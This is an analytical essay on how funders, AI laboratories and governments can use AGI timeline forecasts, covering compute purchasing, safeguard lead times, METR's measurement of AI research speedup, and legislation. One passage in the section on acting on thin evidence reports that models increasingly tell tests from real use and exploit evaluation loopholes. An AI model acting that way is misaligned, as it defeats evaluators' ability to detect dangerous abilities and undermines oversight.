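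Ord's examples are projects that grew for years. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. It asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Dafoe was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, so they show how large the benefits can be but not how often such projects work.

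As with the fast and slow plans earlier, a slow project with a chance s of paying off before the milestone is worth choosing over a fast one only if it would do more than 1/s times as much good. Ord puts s at 0.8 for a five-year project, so it has to be only 1.25 times as good. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines and the field being more neglected today.

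The answer is very different under other timelines. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's August forecast, and expected an Automated Coder to disrupt everything immediately, would give a five-year project less than a 10 percent chance of producing results in time, so it would have to be more than ten times as good as the fast one. For someone with Jurkovic's horizon of a year or less, almost no slow project would be good enough. So a forecast that could move a funder from Kokotajlo's view to Ord's would be worth a lot when she is considering slow projects.

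A funder can also split her money between projects for an early date and projects for a late one. Suppose the good she does at each date grows with the logarithm of what she spends on it, so that each doubling of the money adds the same benefit. If leverage is the same at both dates, she does best by dividing the money in proportion to their probabilities. With $100 million and a belief that the two dates are equally likely, she would spend $50 million on each. If the right probability for the early date is 60 percent, that mistake reduces the good she does by about as much as losing $2 million of her budget would. If it is 75 percent, the reduction is equivalent to losing about $12 million.

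A portfolio protects a funder against moderate errors in her timeline, so small improvements in the forecast are worth only a small share of her budget. For a large funder, that share could still exceed the price of the forecast.

Spreading money for this reason is different from spreading it to avoid regret. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" among the common mistakes. If a funder's grants for early AGI had no diminishing returns and clearly did more good than her other grants, she should put all her money into them, even if she might regret it in 2040.

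### When the important decisions will happen

Trevor Levin, who works on AI at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks most timelines forecast the wrong thing. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* sets out his proposal to forecast when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of these decisions have probably already happened, and others will come after the famous milestones, when people decide what to do with very capable AI. A project can therefore still be valuable after a milestone has passed.

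How likely AI research is to be automated in a given period can differ a lot from how much that period matters to decisions. Levin's timeline, based on Greenblatt's views, gives roughly a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. But Levin reports that, in conversation, Greenblatt put only about 15 percent of "decision importance" before 2029 and 40 percent after 2036. Levin then weights each period by leverage. Compared with work for 2029 to 2036, he counts work for earlier years three times as heavily and work for later years a third as heavily.

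| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin summarizes Greenblatt's case for the high early multiplier. If AI arrives later, many more people will be working on the problem, including world leaders. If it arrives soon, people can aim their work better, because they probably know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved. MacAskill and Taylor add that research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But they point out that delaying some of the work for long timelines has drawbacks, so a funder can't simply do the urgent work first and start the rest later.

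Levin's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, and a funder who offers scholarships faces a similar choice. The student would do no useful work in 2027 and 2028, then be 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036. The degree scores slightly higher than going straight to work if only decision importance counts (1.4 × 45 = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60). Weighting for leverage as well reverses the ranking, with about 60 for the degree and 87 for going straight to work.

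The answer depends mainly on the multiplier for the years before 2029. Going straight to work is better than getting the degree whenever that multiplier is above 1.2. With Levin's multiplier of 3, a new forecast would change the choice only if it cut the importance of the years before 2029 from 15 percent to below 6 percent. Levin took the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be totally wrong. If the multipliers don't already account for the value of the future, applying the ratios from MacAskill and Taylor would reduce the 3 to between 2 and 2.3, and going straight to work would still be better.

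Levin's 44 percent weight for the years before 2029 conflicts with the advice that funders should aim at dates near 2035. He doesn't rule out taking a master's degree or planning for long timelines, and he isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from the one his weights imply. The conflict may arise partly because his example is about a person's labor, and MacAskill and Taylor also favor short timelines for skilled people who can start now. A funder should probably use a lower early multiplier for grants to new organizations than for grants that let experienced people work more.

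### Interventions that don't depend on the date

Some campaigners think AI timelines get too much attention. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. If every small change in the forecast matters to a plan, she wrote, the plan is probably "too finicky to be working on in the first place". Her own plan makes sense whether AI improves faster or slower than expected.

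Elmore also described harm from timelines. She had seen people abandon promising projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, ignoring the good a project does before it peaks and the 50% chance that AI would arrive later.

Levin agreed about medians when he replied two days later, but he listed several choices for which a narrower forecast would be very useful:

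- Campaigners need a different political strategy if the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI.
- Public communication is worth more, compared with research, if the people who make those decisions will still remember what they heard in 2025.
- Graduate school is a worse choice if the decisions will happen before the student finishes.
- Philanthropists have weaker reasons to save their money if the decisions are only a few years away.
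- Research on the safety of today's models is worth more if the most transformative systems will resemble them.

He added that well-supported forecasts had already helped get governments and other outsiders to take AI seriously. Elmore replied that timelines were a poor tool for persuasion because they cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast.

Elmore's argument works for a funder with one option that is clearly best at every plausible date. But that funder would still have to decide how fast to spend, which is the decision in Cook's model and on Levin's list. Elmore said that career planning was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and that her complaint was mostly about the choice of interventions.

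Most of the choices on Levin's list depend on whether the important decisions fall before or after some particular point, such as the end of the current presidential term in January 2029, so a better forecast of later dates might not affect them. In the same discussion, Todd advised against changing plans from month to month, but thought that timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans. He also estimated that investing in careers, organizations or movements could multiply someone's leverage about tenfold. If that is right, some slow projects would be worth funding even with little more than a 10 percent chance of finishing in time.

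## AI laboratories: buying computing power and preparing safeguards

An AI laboratory has less room to correct a mistake than a funder, who can spend faster next year after spending too slowly this year. The laboratory may have to pay for the computing power it ordered even if customers don't appear. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has explained in unusual detail how he thinks about this risk.

### The danger of ordering a year too early

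In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might well exist within one to three years. Patel then asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could.

Amodei replied that a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 what it would need in 2027. Its revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach a rate of $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order computing power to match. But if it did and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Fivefold growth, or tenfold growth a year late, would also ruin the company. He had therefore ordered enough to do well if demand grew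 strongly, but not enough for another full tenfold rise.

Amodei also gave a simplified example of a laboratory's finances. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing power and uses half of it for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It breaks even if revenue is a third below plan. If the plan assumed tenfold annual growth, a delay of only two months would cause that shortfall. With threefold growth, it would take a delay of about four months. AI timeline forecasts are much less precise than that. In August, the AI Futures forecasters' medians for a single milestone were up to 26 months apart.

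Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale shows how much money an AI laboratory can commit to computing power years in advance. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that $125 billion to $150 billion of the company's commitments are for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the total commitments as high as $750 billion when chip leases are included. Anthropic must pay much of this regardless of how much computing power its customers use, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice.

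So far, demand has been stronger than Amodei was willing to plan for. Tenfold growth would have brought revenue to a rate of about $42 billion a year by mid-August. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year. But that was only 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and four quarters of such growth would multiply revenue by 4.4. That is less than the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had ordered computing power for tenfold growth. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again. Most of the bills are still to come, so it's too early to tell whether Anthropic ordered the right amount.

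### How much to order

Suppose a laboratory expects to need $100 billion of computing power in two years, with a standard deviation of $20 billion. Each $1 billion it falls short costs it $3 billion in lost business and slower research, and each $1 billion it buys but doesn't need costs it $1 billion.

The laboratory can decide on each additional $1 billion separately. If it turns out to need that capacity, ordering it saves $3 billion, and if not, ordering it wastes $1 billion. The purchase is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. So the laboratory should keep adding to its order until there's a 75 percent chance that the order will cover demand. In general, it should order up to the percentile given by

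shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The rule works for any distribution of demand if the cost per unit of shortage and the cost per unit of surplus are both constant.

If demand is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the 75th percentile is 0.67σ above the average, so the laboratory should order about $113.5 billion. It will still usually have too much or too little. The expected cost of the mismatch is

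(3 + 1) × 0.318 × σ ≈ 1.27σ,

where 0.318 is the height of the standard normal curve at the 75th percentile. That comes to $25.4 billion here. Halving the uncertainty to $10 billion would halve the cost to $12.7 billion.

An order for computing power is like a long series of yes/no purchases, each worth making if the chance that it will be needed is above 25 percent. That chance differs between purchases and is always close to 25 percent for some of them, so even a slightly better forecast changes the size of the order. A slightly better forecast often doesn't change the decision about a single yes/no precaution.

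The right percentile of forecast demand to order up to depends on costs that people dispute. In Amodei's simplified example, each dollar spent on serving customers brings in $3. Ordering a dollar too little therefore costs the laboratory $2, the $3 of lost revenue minus the dollar saved, while ordering a dollar too much costs it $1. With those costs, it should order up to the 67th percentile. If it could use spare capacity for research worth half the capacity's price, it should order up to the 80th percentile. If a surplus cost twice its price because it put the company at risk, the laboratory should order only up to the median.

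Patel and Amodei disagreed about these costs as well as about timing. Patel argued that a laboratory with a country of geniuses would find plenty of research for them to do, and that a rival with more computing power would get ahead. Amodei said that extra research spending has diminishing returns, and that the rival might go bankrupt first. Two laboratories with the same AI timeline could therefore order very different amounts of computing power, and a better timeline forecast wouldn't settle which was right.

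A laboratory can also gain a lot by making better use of the forecast it already has. If it ordered $100 billion of computing power, the average demand, its expected mismatch cost would be about 1.6σ, or $31.9 billion. Ordering up to the 75th percentile of demand instead would save $6.5 billion.

### What a better demand forecast saves

Suppose the laboratory can buy a new forecast, and ρ is the correlation between that forecast and demand. If both are normally distributed, the forecast reduces the standard deviation from σ to

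σ × √(1 − ρ²).

The mismatch cost falls by the same proportion.

| Correlation with demand | Reduction in mismatch cost | Saving for this laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | $0.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 8% | $2.1 billion |
| 0.6 | 20% | $5.1 billion |
| 0.8 | 40% | $10.2 billion |
| 0.87 | About half | $12.7 billion |

Weak forecasts reduce the cost very little. When the correlation is low, the saving grows with its square, so raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the forecast about four times as valuable. Radner and Stiglitz's result therefore holds here too, even though the laboratory can adjust its order by any amount.

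Although the forecast saves only 2 percent of the cost, that is $500 million on average, so the laboratory should be willing to pay a few million dollars for it. For a company ordering at this scale, paying for a forecast is easier than finding one that adds even this much to what its own staff know.

The laboratory needs to predict when revenue will arrive as well as when the technology will. Amodei was fairly confident about the technology, but much less sure how long the trillions in revenue would take to follow. He thought it could take one year or two, and didn't entirely rule out five. Suppose demand depends on the sum of these two delays, they are independent, and the revenue delay has twice the standard deviation of the technology delay. A perfect AI timeline forecast would then reduce the standard deviation of the total from √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, to 2, which would cut the mismatch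 cost by only 11 percent. If the two delays were equally uncertain, it would cut the cost by 29 percent.

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue would therefore probably help more with these orders than forecasts of AGI. Recent revenue forecasts have also been poor, so there is room to improve them.

Laboratories can reduce the risk in other ways too. Anthropic offers customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which makes demand more predictable. This protection is still small. According to Kahn, in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or roughly 2 percent of its cloud commitments. It also had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, which would help it survive a delay. It can also order more computing power later, as it did between May and October, when it made deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing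 power through 2029. A laboratory that can fill a shortage quickly loses less from one, so it should order less in advance.

### Safeguards that wait for a test result

Laboratories mostly decide when to add safeguards by what their models can do, rather than by date. Their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, list levels of ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the laboratory will apply at each level.

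A laboratory doesn't need a forecast to decide when to build a safeguard if its tests are reliable and the safeguard is quick to build. Suppose it can build a filter against dangerous requests in one month and always tests a new model two months before release. It can wait for the test result before starting on the filter, so even a perfect AI timeline forecast would be worth nothing for this decision. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend basing safety and security measures on how AI capabilities develop, while investing in innovation whatever the timeline.

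Some safeguards take much longer than a month. Protecting models from a foreign intelligence service may require new hardware, new buildings and specialist staff. Suppose this takes 18 months. A laboratory that starts when a model fails the test will have a dangerous model and weak security for that whole time, unless it stops using the model.

The ordering rule also works for dates. Suppose the laboratory loses 1 unit for each month it has the security too early and 9 units for each month it has it too late. Finishing a month later saves 1 unit if the dangerous model hasn't arrived by then and loses 9 if it has. The laboratory should finish by the date when the chance that the model has arrived reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. It therefore needs to know the early end of the timeline and could safely ignore the median.

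In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters Halstead and Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. If the Automated Coder was the dangerous milestone, a laboratory would have had to start an 18-month project in July 2025 to finish by the earlier date, or in December 2025 to finish by the later one. Both start dates had passed, so all three forecasts supported starting immediately. A four-month project would have had to start in September 2026 or February 2027, so the laboratory would have had a reason to ask which forecast was right.

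A laboratory can also set an early warning level, so that a model triggers the preparations before it is dangerous. Choosing that level requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Suppose the laboratory sets it a year's progress below the danger level, based on the historical rate. The warning would come about nine months ahead if progress were 1.3 times as fast as that rate, six months ahead if it were twice as fast, and four months ahead if it were three times as fast. Preparations that take eight months would be finished in time only in the first case.

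### The EU's forecasting requirement

European regulators have made this kind of forecast part of a company's safety planning. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies to only a few providers of the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote that chapter in working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

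Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached, justify the estimate, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework.

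The requirement covers a useful date, because a company will need its next set of safeguards when it reaches the next tier. But a company could meet the requirement with a range of dates too vague to use. It couldn't work out from "between 2027 and 2030" when to begin an 18-month security project, but it could from the date by which it has a 10 percent chance of reaching the tier. Regulators could make the estimates much more useful by asking for the chance of reaching the next tier within each safeguard's lead time.

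Companies also have to review their frameworks at least every 12 months and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the following 12 months. They must review a framework sooner if they have good reason to think it has become inadequate, for example because a model's abilities have changed materially. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, which makes this exception important.

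### Measuring the speedup at Anthropic

One trigger in Anthropic's policy is the pace of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the trigger when its models' abilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

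METR tried to measure this directly when it assessed Anthropic in the fall. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

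The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

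This measurement served much of the purpose of a forecast. Anthropic's trigger depends on the current pace of research, so nobody had to predict the date of AGI to judge whether the company had reached the trigger. The measurement also corrected people's predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's part of the work took only about half a person-year.

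Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, used a simple model to work out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half the progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labor and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra says the true figure could easily be much higher or lower, and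 using it to estimate a date for superintelligence requires further assumptions about whether the acceleration will compound.

The measurement was clearer about the general direction than about whether the trigger had been met. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic's share prospectus said only that it "may imminently meet" it. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*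 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

When a measurement falls this close to a trigger, a laboratory has to act on the probability that the trigger has been crossed. If failing to respond to a real crossing would be three times as bad as responding to a false one, the laboratory should respond once that probability is above 25 percent. On METR's figures, the probability in Anthropic's case was well above 25 percent, so a more precise measurement would have been worth little for this decision unless it could have brought the probability below that level.

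Anthropic probably learned less from the assessment than outsiders did, since it already had the data and its own estimate was close to METR's. The outside check was still useful, because laboratories can misread their own evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research, but may be reluctant to share the results because competitors could see them.

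Laboratories may not be able to rely on measurement instead of forecasts for much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in late November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If tests can no longer show whether a model has reached a dangerous level, a laboratory will need a forecast to decide when to build even a filter that takes only a month.

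## Governments: which policies depend on the date

A government usually has to pass a law to do what a laboratory can decide in a meeting, so it has to start earlier and with less evidence. In a RAND analysis, Sarma and colleagues set out the arguments for and against preparing now for AGI to arrive early.

The argument for preparing now is that being late is worse than being early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvised. If it arrived in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have hired technical experts and built testing facilities sooner than it needed to, but it could still use them.

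The argument against is that hasty precautions also do harm. Large companies can afford to comply with regulation more easily than startups. Restrictions on open-source models could leave a few laboratories with more power, and badly designed limits could stop people from using AI for defense. Sarma and colleagues think these harms are easy to underrate because nobody can count the research projects that never began. They add that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by repeatedly pointing to a possible catastrophe.

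The first argument is most convincing for testing facilities, which are fairly cheap and useful in many futures. The second is most convincing for strict rules, which cost more and may be badly designed if lawmakers write them too soon. Sarma and colleagues sort policies in much the same way.

| Policy | Does it depend on the date? | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | No | Now |
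| Support for research, infrastructure and training | No | Continuously |
| Strict near-term safety requirements | Yes, they assume an early date | When AI shows dangerous abilities |
| Waiting to see before helping workers adjust | Yes, it assumes a late date | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change |

### What a better date would add

Sarma and colleagues argue that even if governments should mostly build up their ability to adapt, they still need better forecasts. They say forecasting reduces the risk of surprise, helps officials tell which policies depend on the date, and shows them when to reconsider those policies. They don't think the goal is to predict exact dates.

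A better forecast of the date is worth nothing for the first two rows of the table, except perhaps for deciding how many testers to hire and how quickly. Most of its value has to come from the other two rows.

The claim about surprise is harder to accept as it stands, because an early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. They therefore advise against tripwires that trigger a response automatically. Officials can't easily define the right threshold in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it.

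That caution is reasonable, but it can leave officials with indicators that nobody has to respond to. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which the best models were still well below experts. By September, AI had scored 94 percent on it. An official watching that indicator would have learned that progress was fast but would have had no prepared decision to make. A government could avoid both problems by requiring ministers to adopt or publicly reject a prepared measure within, say, 60 days of a trigger.

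Another of their proposed triggers is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, at which point planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away. A government that waited for this before drafting a law could easily be too late.

### Three and a half years' notice

Suppose Congress takes two years to pass an AI law, and most of its measures start 18 months later. If Congress began in December 2026, those measures would start in June 2030. Lawmakers would therefore need to forecast AI's abilities three and a half years ahead. If they waited to begin until a trigger that came one year before a dangerous milestone, the measures would start two and a half years after the milestone.

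The 18-month delay comes from the draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives outlined in November. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious proposals in Congress but calls the delay its biggest problem.

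The two years are a guess and may be optimistic. Two representatives released a discussion draft of a broader AI bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on July 23, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. But introducing a bill is easier than passing it. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

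A start date of June 2030 is late by some forecasts and very early by others. In August, Kokotajlo gave more than a 90 percent chance that an Automated Coder would exist by then. Halstead and Lifland both put the chance above 50 percent. The LEAP panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. But even Kokotajlo could support the law, because if it had a 5 percent chance of starting in time to avert 40 percent of a $1 trillion loss, it would be worth $20 billion on average.

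The forecast matters more for deciding which measures to start first. If every measure started as soon as the law passed, the date would move from June 2030 to December 2028, just before Halstead's median. The draft already does this for one power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get it almost immediately.

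Once that power exists, its lead time falls from years to days. The secretary could then wait for a test result or an incident instead of relying on an AI timeline, just as a laboratory can wait if it can build its filter in a month. Passing such powers early therefore reduces the need for better forecasts. The same is true of programs to help workers. Sarma and colleagues want the government to build these programs first, then provide help in response to observed job losses. They warn that very rapid automation could overwhelm even those programs.

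### The voluntary route

Governments can move faster when companies agree to cooperate. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The White House has since given the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

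That is about three months from signature to deadline, compared with three and a half years for the law. With a three-month lead time, a trigger that gives a year's warning is early enough. But the accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) and leaves companies to police themselves (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so a company could ignore it just when compliance became expensive.

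A government that could have only the accord or the law would face the same choice as the team with a fast plan and a slow plan. If the accord averted 10 percent of the loss and the law 40 percent, the law would again need more than a 25 percent chance of starting in time to be the better choice. If the Automated Coder is the dangerous milestone, the law would be better under Lifland's August forecast and the accord would be better under Kokotajlo's.

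In practice, a government can have both the accord and a law. The companies' auditors don't take up time in Congress, so a better forecast would add little to this decision. A better forecast would become valuable if the accord made lawmakers feel they no longer needed a law, because the government would then in effect be choosing between the two.

### Acting on thin evidence

Ministers also have to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

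AI companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025. Several tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. They could change the safeguards fairly easily later.

A law is harder to change, so lawmakers have to forecast whether it will still work when it takes effect. Suppose they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, so they cover all models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. After three and a half years, developers will need about one-eleventh as much computing power to produce a model with that ability if their efficiency doubles each year, and about one forty-seventh if it triples each year. A threshold that suits the first trend would miss many dangerous models under the second.

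To choose a limit, lawmakers would need a forecast of efficiency rather than of the date of AGI. Alternatively, they could let the regulator change the limit every year. This would also reduce the main danger of acting early, which is that a bad rule stays in place.

Waiting may not bring much better evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. This risk weakens RAND's advice to base security measures on demonstrated abilities. Sarma and colleagues partly allow for it by also saying that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

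### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts from the value US agencies put on a life when they set safety policy, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

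In Jones's model, the danger comes once, after a known number of years. Until then, the country spends a share x of its income each year on reducing the risk, which falls to

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ × (1 − e^(−αx))].

Here δ₀ is the risk if the country spends nothing, φ is the largest share of the risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and ten years away, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values only the lives of people alive today.

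| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Danger is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove up to 80 percent of the risk | 20.8% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the version published as a book chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

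These figures are too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the baseline case, this spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones appears to have compared the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of all ten.

Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten, so the 15.8 percent is the best spending for a 10 percent risk. For a 1 percent risk, the best spending is zero, and it rises above zero only when the risk is more than about 2.4 percent, or 0.8 percent if one future generation also counts. Large budgets can still be justified, because the AI researchers in a survey that Jones cites gave a median risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the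 best spending in the model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future.

The correction also makes the date more important. With a 5 percent risk, the best spending is 16.9 percent of GDP a year if the danger is 5 years away, 8.3 percent if it is 10 years away, and 1.5 percent if it is 20 years away. The total is almost the same in the first two cases, at about 84 percent of one year's GDP, so the date mainly determines how fast to spend it. The 20-year figure is much lower largely because people alive today would have fewer years left to lose by then. A government that planned for 10 years but had only 5 would lose about a quarter of the net benefit.

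At this level of risk, a government that spends almost nothing should spend more whichever date is right. But the model doesn't estimate whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent, or how much the spending would achieve. Both are inputs, and they determine whether the government should spend anything.

### Why a pause depends on the forecast

A better forecast can still be very valuable for policies that are expensive and hard to reverse. Suppose a government estimates a 20 percent chance that a dangerous milestone will arrive within a few years and cause a loss of $1 trillion. A better forecast would move that estimate to either 5 percent or 35 percent, with equal chances. The government considers three policies separately.

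| Policy | Cost | Share of loss averted | Action threshold | Value of the improved forecast | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agency | $1 billion | 5% | 2% | $0 | $0.8 billion |
| Strict safety rules | $20 billion | 20% | 10% | $5 billion | $16 billion |
| Pause in AI development | $150 billion | 50% | 30% | $12.5 billion | $70 billion |

The government should set up the testing agency whether the forecast is 5, 20 or 35 percent, so the improved forecast is worth nothing for that decision. Even perfect information could be worth nothing for it if the agency would be useful without the danger, as Sarma and colleagues expect. The improved forecast changes the decision about the rules only if it comes out at 5 percent, and the decision about the pause only if it comes out at 35 percent.

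The decision to pause AI depends more on the forecast because governments may not be able to start and stop a pause freely. Researchers might move abroad, and voters who had accepted one pause and seen no reason for it might refuse another. A government also can't undo a decision to wait if AI passes the dangerous milestone in the meantime. If pauses were easy to start and stop, governments could begin one now and end it if the next forecast was reassuring, and a mistake would delay progress by only a few months.

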